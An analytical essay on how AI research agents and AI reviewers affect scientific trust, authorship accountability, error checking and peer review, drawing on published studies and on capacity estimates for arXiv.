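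The best reply also uses the parrot example. A listener who knows that the parrot is nearly always right can learn from it that something red is nearby. People learn the temperature from a thermometer in the same way, without expecting it to defend its reading.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that this reply covers AI. She defends the view that scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. But nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its results. *Of opaque oracles* responds with the example of AlphaFold2, arguing that what matters is whether trustworthy researchers have tested the program and established that it is reliable for a given use.

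The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person of sound judgement who has watched a machine perform reliably may vouch for it without a full explanation of how it works. On both views, someone must have tested the machine on the kind of claim in question.

Reliability is harder to establish for a machine-written paper than for an AlphaFold2 prediction. AlphaFold2 makes one kind of prediction, which laboratories can check against measured protein shapes. A research agent makes many kinds of claim in a single paper, and some kinds are more reliable than others. Kosmos, for example, was right far more often about data analysis than about interpretation, but both kinds of sentence sound equally confident. The thermometer reply therefore works for a regression coefficient from a workflow with a known success rate, but not yet for the paragraph interpreting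 that coefficient.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) point out that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, much as they might use a spokesperson. A scientist who signs and submits an agent's paper therefore makes it their own testimony. But the signature gives readers only as much reason to believe the paper as the scientist has, and a scientist who has only read the draft has little.

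This argument challenges the trustworthiness of the literature but not its truth, because a paper may be entirely correct even if nobody can vouch for it.

### Do researchers understand less than they think?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are concerned with what AI tools lead their users to believe about themselves. Their argument runs like this:

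1. People who can draw on other people's knowledge tend to mistake it for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though they had no basis for this.
2. AI tools encourage the same mistake, because they seem objective and more capable than any human.
3. Scientists who trust these tools will therefore overrate their own understanding, and may not notice what their research leaves out.

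Messeri and Crockett describe three forms of this illusion:

- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A scientist whose model predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy may think it explains the outcome, but a model can predict well without resembling the process that produced the data.
- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that researchers are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. ScientistTwo, for example, needs a dataset and a score to beat, so its successes reveal nothing about questions that have neither.
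- The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent everyone's, when it reflects its developers and training data. Claude Code's unusual default in the immigration study, for example, could pass for the neutral choice.

Experiments since then have mostly tested explanatory depth. In the cleanest, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students had to explain the answers to four questions. One group first asked a chatbot, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same answers as ordinary text, and a third got no answers. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations and then rated them. The chatbot group's ratings differed most from its predictions, and its explanations were less accurate than the text group's. Since these two groups received the same information,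 the difference must come from getting it through a chatbot.

In another study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, they scored three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by four points. People who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately, so technical knowledge probably doesn't prevent overconfidence. The study compared scores with a norm population, so it doesn't show how much the same people would have overestimated themselves without AI.

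Explanations can make this worse. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding explanations written by a language model to charts of an AI system's decisions raised people's sense of understanding by about half a standard deviation, and that this went with greater trust in the system. The study measured how well people felt they understood, so they may have trusted the system more without knowing more about it.

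These were mostly short tasks that had little to do with the participants' own work. A chemist reading an agent's report on a reaction she has studied for years may judge her own understanding more accurately. A more general reply, which *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* attributes to Shiffrin and colleagues, is that some illusions of understanding have always been part of science. The commentary accepts this but argues that handing one's thinking to a language model adds avoidable illusions.

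A biologist who overrates her grasp of a colleague's statistics can still ask the colleague, who will notice if she has misunderstood. If an agent did the statistics and nobody has followed them, she has no such colleague to ask. The problem Messeri and Crockett describe could therefore mainly leave the literature less well understood. It could also indirectly make the literature less accurate, because people who think they already understand a result have less reason to check it.

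### Who answers for a hundred papers a month?

Resnik and colleagues deny that AI agents can be authors, for reasons that have little to do with how much work the agents do:

1. An author must be able to consent to publication and take moral responsibility for the work.
2. Only a moral agent can do this. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, though a parent who failed to supervise the child may be.
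3. Current AI agents can cause things to happen, but they don't understand moral duties or act from them.
4. They therefore can't be authors, and responsibility for their work falls on the people who use them.

Those people must oversee the agent throughout the project, much as they would a graduate student. They must also disclose which system they used and what it did. After publication, they must answer questions, correct mistakes and respond to any allegation of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues hold that using AI in research without reviewing its output would be reckless, and US federal rules allow findings of misconduct for recklessness.

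If one scientist in a laboratory signed a hundred agent-written papers a month, the same disclosure paragraph could go into every paper, but oversight would be difficult. In a month of 21 eight-hour days, the scientist would have about 100 minutes for each paper. ScientistTwo's papers have about 37 references each, so even a scientist who checked nothing else would have less than three minutes for each reference. Under *AI and authorship*, a set of publishing norms, authors should also verify the data, code, statistical claims and conclusions. The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 days on each paper, and at that pace the laboratory would need about 62 teams.

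The scientist could still be accountable in a limited way, much as a car maker answers for vehicles its directors never inspected and recalls all of them when one part proves faulty. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tracking number, which would help people find other papers affected by the same fault. But when someone asks about a particular paper, the scientist would have to ask an agent and pass on the reply. If oversight takes a week per paper, one person can properly answer for about four a month, so these duties limit output. Resnik and colleagues accept some loss of efficiency. They want people to contribute more from the start when an agent would otherwise do so much that no human qualifies as an author.

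Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper, but replies that science doesn't hold its authors to this standard. Journals could drop the requirement, enforce it and change their practices substantially, or ask each author to answer only for their own intellectual contribution. The last option would suit many human teams, but in the hundred-paper laboratory the scientist could answer for the choice of topic, and nobody could answer for the analyses.

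Naming a responsible human doesn't guarantee that a paper can be trusted either. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes describe a widely cited review of the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate that seemed independent. Documents from legal proceedings against Monsanto, which manufactured glyphosate, revealed that the company's employees had ghostwritten the review. Accountability helped expose the deception, because a court case could force the company to produce its records, but the review continued to influence citations and policy documents afterwards.

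When nobody is accountable for a paper, it may be less trustworthy because readers cannot count on anyone to deal with its mistakes. Over time, published research may also become less accurate, because mistakes that nobody has a duty to correct tend to stay.

### Older work that no one person could follow

Long before AI agents existed, scientists were publishing results that no individual could vouch for. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number was produced. Collaborations have since grown, and a 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors.

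According to Hardwig, we can say either that each member of such a team knows the result without having all the evidence, or that only the group knows it. Both descriptions fit the physicists because each piece of evidence was held by at least one of them. A few members wrote the draft, and then the whole team met to argue about the analysis. In an agent's study, there may be evidence that no person has. A team of agents can divide the work in the same way, though copies of one model are worse at checking one another.

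Computer-assisted proofs look like a closer match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. A computer checked well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to verify by hand, and some mathematicians hesitated to call the result a proof. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* draws a similar worry from recent remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao: an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it, and somebody very skilled needs to check it.

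But Appel and Haken knew why checking those cases would prove the theorem. They had designed the procedure, and others could write their own programs to repeat it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to verify the entire argument, as Lean now does for AI-written proofs. This made the theorem more trustworthy without providing a short explanation of why it is true. An agent's empirical study is harder to verify because it contains many decisions about samples, measures and exclusions, and no single procedure checks them all.

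The physicists' arrangement would be easier to copy. Journals could require a named person to answer for each major part of an agent's study, such as the sample, the main measure and the central analysis. Nobody would have to understand the whole study, but a reader with a question about the sample would have someone to ask.

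## Can checking keep pace with production?

Naming someone to answer for each part of a study helps only if other people have time to ask questions. Automated checkers also take up time, because experts have to decide whether each suspected error is real, and this work grows with the number of papers.

### How many people would it take?

Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per machine-learning paper. Times Higher Education reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October 2026. At the same rate, the checker would raise about 196,000 flags on those papers. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each flag, judging them all would take about 49,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for just over 300 people at 160 hours each.

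Running the checker costs far less than having experts judge its output. Checking all of the month's submissions would cost at most $21,000, at less than $0.50 per paper. Paying experts $50 an hour to judge the output would cost about $2.5 million.

The biggest assumption is that a rate from machine-learning papers applies to every field on arXiv. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics or formulas, so papers with few equations might get fewer flags. The rate also comes from published papers, which had already been revised in response to referees, so new submissions may contain more mistakes. The 15 minutes is also a guess, since a wrong cross-reference takes a minute to confirm and a dense proof can take days. The table shows how the estimate changes with some of these assumptions.

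| Assumption | Flags a month | Hours | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate (83% of flags are correct) | 196,000 | 49,000 | 310 |
| Half as many flags per paper | 98,000 | 25,000 | 150 |
| Same number of real errors, but only 50% of flags are correct | 327,000 | 82,000 | 510 |
| Same number of real errors and no false flags | 163,000 | 41,000 | 260 |
| Only flags marked as potentially substantive | 17,000 | 4,400 | 30 |
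| The same flags, at an hour each | 17,000 | 17,000 | 110 |

Higher precision saves a lot of work when half of the flags are false, but going from 83% to 100% saves only 17%. Ranking flags by severity saves much more. The checker marked at least one flag as potentially substantive in about 27% of papers. Experts examined 60 of these papers and confirmed 76 of the marked flags, which suggests that each of these papers has about 1.5 marked flags, including false ones.

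But ranking also misses some serious errors. The experts considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker had marked only 62 of them, so someone who read only the marked flags would have missed 24.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a language model to map a paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network, and rate an error as less severe the more steps it is from a main claim. When they planted 1,164 contradictions in conference papers, AI reviewers caught a smaller share of those further from a main claim. The errors these reviewers miss may therefore tend to be less important, though a small mistake in preparing the data can be many steps from a main claim and still invalidate it.

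Authors could judge most of the flags themselves. At 4.66 flags per paper and 15 minutes per flag, this would take about 70 minutes per paper, far less than it takes to write one. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) already works this way. Each eligible author could submit one paper for private feedback before the NeurIPS 2026 deadline, as Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*.

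Private feedback works only if authors act on it, and they can dismiss a correct flag without anyone else finding out. A server could instead ask authors to submit the flags with their replies, and have experts check a random 5%. On the starting estimate, that would take about 15 people.

### AI in peer review today

Finding errors is only part of a referee's job, and conferences are already experimenting with AI for the rest. Jayaram and colleagues, who built PAT, distinguish four roles that AI could play, each with its own risks:

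1. **A tool for authors.** AI helps authors improve a paper before they submit it. It may also remove the obvious flaws from a weak paper, so that referees have to work harder to recognise it as weak.
2. **A tool for reviewers.** AI helps a referee understand the paper and draft a review. The referee may then spend the time checking the AI's criticisms instead of the paper, or defend a false one to avoid embarrassment.
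3. **A supporting reviewer.** AI writes a full review of objective matters, such as proofs and experimental design, and people make the decision. In a variant that Jayaram and colleagues call Role 3.5, it also gives a rating or recommends a decision. Its hallucinations could then affect which papers get in.
4. **Full automation.** AI runs the whole process, for example on a preprint server that hosts only papers an AI agent has approved. If every paper faces the same reviewer, the range of opinion may narrow.

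The AAAI-26 conference tried the third role in late 2025, when it added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In a separate test on planted errors, it found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

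In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. However, respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused too much on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

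These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers are good at different things, so using both should improve the reviews. But using both doesn't reduce the work. The human reviewers still had to write their reviews, and many participants complained about the length of the AI ones. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. AAAI also needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, while submissions about doubled.

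Other reviewers use AI without telling anyone. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran Pangram's detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement. As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022, and it didn't classify any human-written review as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the result.

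If the AI-written reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of getting at least one. Scores in these reviews were also higher on average. Emi concludes that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews, but another possible explanation is that lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI.

ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. The quantum information conference QIP has similar rules in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* and also requires reviewers to evaluate each paper themselves. Such rules are hard to enforce. The organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of survey respondents under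 the ban had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy had used one in a prohibited way.

The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is reassuring about limited AI help, but because so many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment can't show what would happen if nobody used AI. NeurIPS designed an experiment that should reveal more about how to use these tools. One group of reviewers gets minimal guidance on working with a language model, and another gets structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them.

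### When the author and the referee use the same model

An author may use a model to write and check a paper, and the referee and the journal may then use the same model to review it. These three approvals are worth much less than approvals from three independent reviewers, because once the author has fixed everything the model flagged, the remaining errors are the ones it tends to miss.

Suppose that 1,000 draft papers each contain one serious error and that any checker finds 80% of these errors on its first reading. The table shows how many errors remain after each check.

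| Checkers | After the author | After the referee | After the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that make independent mistakes | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| One model, where each later run finds a tenth of what is left | 200 | 180 | 162 |
| One model that always gives the same answer | 200 | 200 | 200 |

On the SPOT benchmark of acknowledged errors in papers, OpenAI's o3 found 21% of the errors in a single run and 38% in at least one of four runs. If the runs had been independent, four would have found 61%. The three extra runs caught only about a fifth of the errors that one run missed, or about 8% of the remaining errors per run. This is partly because o3 could not find some errors at all, such as duplicated images. Switching to another model helps only if that model can find them.

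Nobody knows how often an author and a referee use the same model, but both often use AI. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 papers (28%) submitted to its 2026 position paper track had signs of AI-generated text throughout. Emi points out that an AI review is largely redundant for authors who have asked a model to criticise their paper. It can still mislead an editor who doesn't know that the author got a favourable review by first removing everything the model would criticise. Some authors also write to sway AI reviewers, which makes a favourable review from a single model even less reliable.

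### What each remedy would catch

If authors had to submit their code and data, a journal could rerun every analysis automatically. This would catch missing files, code that won't run and published numbers that the code doesn't produce, but not mistakes in code that does run. It could also deter fabrication, because people who invent data usually withhold the raw files, as Kubota and colleagues note. Rerunning a regression takes minutes, but a machine-learning study can require training a large model again. Compliance with existing sharing rules also varies widely, according to Kubota and colleagues. Part of the problem is that the person who does a check has to do the work, while everyone benefits from it.

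Authors could also provide a record that links each reported number to the file it came from, as the society of 936 agents did. A program could then find mistyped and invented numbers without rerunning the study. Such a record for the black plastic study would have linked the reference dose to a calculation, and a program would have found the missing zero. But the program would have accepted the exposure estimate, because it came from the calculation on file, which used a misread formula. An agent can create such a record as it works with almost no extra work, while a person compiling one afterwards may need days.

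Specification search leaves no trace in the final code or the numbers. To prevent it, researchers can register an analysis plan by publishing their hypothesis, sample and main test before they see the data. Readers then know which test the authors chose in advance, even if an agent later ran 300 others. Writing the plan takes the authors some time. A language model could then compare the paper with the plan.

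However, registration works only if the authors haven't seen the data. With a public dataset like the NHANES health survey, an agent can run hundreds of analyses and register the best one the same day. Registration is therefore most useful for studies that collect new data or use data that the owner releases only after the authors register a plan.

A cap on submissions can give moderators more time for each paper, though it doesn't catch errors itself. arXiv's cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having co-authors take turns submitting. The cap holds back productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) points out that even rejected papers count towards the limit, and objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have.

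arXiv's one-year suspension for unchecked AI output penalises carelessness instead of productivity, but CERN Courier (2026) reports that it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or an instruction that the model left in the text. Authors can avoid a suspension by removing these signs, even if the analysis is still wrong.

Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers that appear to be mostly AI-written, because they can't assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. This saves the reviewers time but doesn't identify errors, and it could penalise an author who did the research carefully and used AI only for the prose. The statement says that evidence of AI writing is an imperfect signal and not a long-term solution.

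Journals could also use checkers from different model families to catch errors that the author's model misses. In the test of OpenAIReview, six models combined caught about 41% of the planted errors that the best system missed. Another run costs less than a dollar per paper, but it creates more flags for people to judge. If a second checker flagged as many mistakes as the first and half of them were new, arXiv would need about 150 more people. arXiv could reduce the work by considering only flags that both checkers raised, but it would lose the errors that only one checker can find, which are the reason for using two.

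### Will AI checking restore the balance?

Jayaram and colleagues argue that human review can't grow as fast as AI-assisted research, so AI has to do more of the reviewing. ICLR and ICML received 44,180 submissions for 2026, 86% more than the year before, and no conference can keep recruiting experts at that rate. Computing capacity can grow with the number of papers. At AAAI's price per review, an AI review for every arXiv submission in October would have cost about $42,000. At ICML, PAT returned its feedback in about 30 minutes, soon enough for authors to fix mistakes before a referee saw them. If most authors did this, referees could spend less time looking for errors and more time judging whether the work is important.

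The opposing view is that faster production can slow science down, even if every paper is free of errors. Suppose a field publishes 200 papers a month, 20 of them important, and a researcher has time to read 20. If she picks at random, she reads two important papers on average. If the field publishes 400 papers a month and still only 20 are important, she reads one. She can avoid this loss only by getting better at choosing what to read.

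AI reviewers may not help much with that choice. The most frequent complaint in the written comments on AAAI's pilot was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. PAT doesn't rank papers. If authors use AI to remove obvious flaws, weak papers also become harder to tell from strong ones.

Experiments also limit the pace of checking. Google DeepMind says AI agents make ideas easy to generate, but testing them remains slow because cells need time to grow and chemical reactions take time to complete. Automated laboratories can run more tests at once, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, Thang Luong, who led the work on Google's Aletheia system, warns of "proof indigestion" if AI produces results faster than people can review them.

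Extra ideas don't slow a laboratory down by themselves, since it can ignore them. If it can test 20 ideas a year and 10% of all ideas are good, it will find two good ones a year on average, whether it picks at random from 100 ideas or 1,000. It will find fewer if the extra ideas are worse and it can't tell which ones they are, and more if an agent can rank the ideas well.

The first view is therefore stronger for errors that a program can find in a paper or its code, because checking for them takes little effort and authors can do much of the remaining work. The second view is stronger for choosing what to read and what to test. Better error checking would help with those choices only by giving experts more time to make them.
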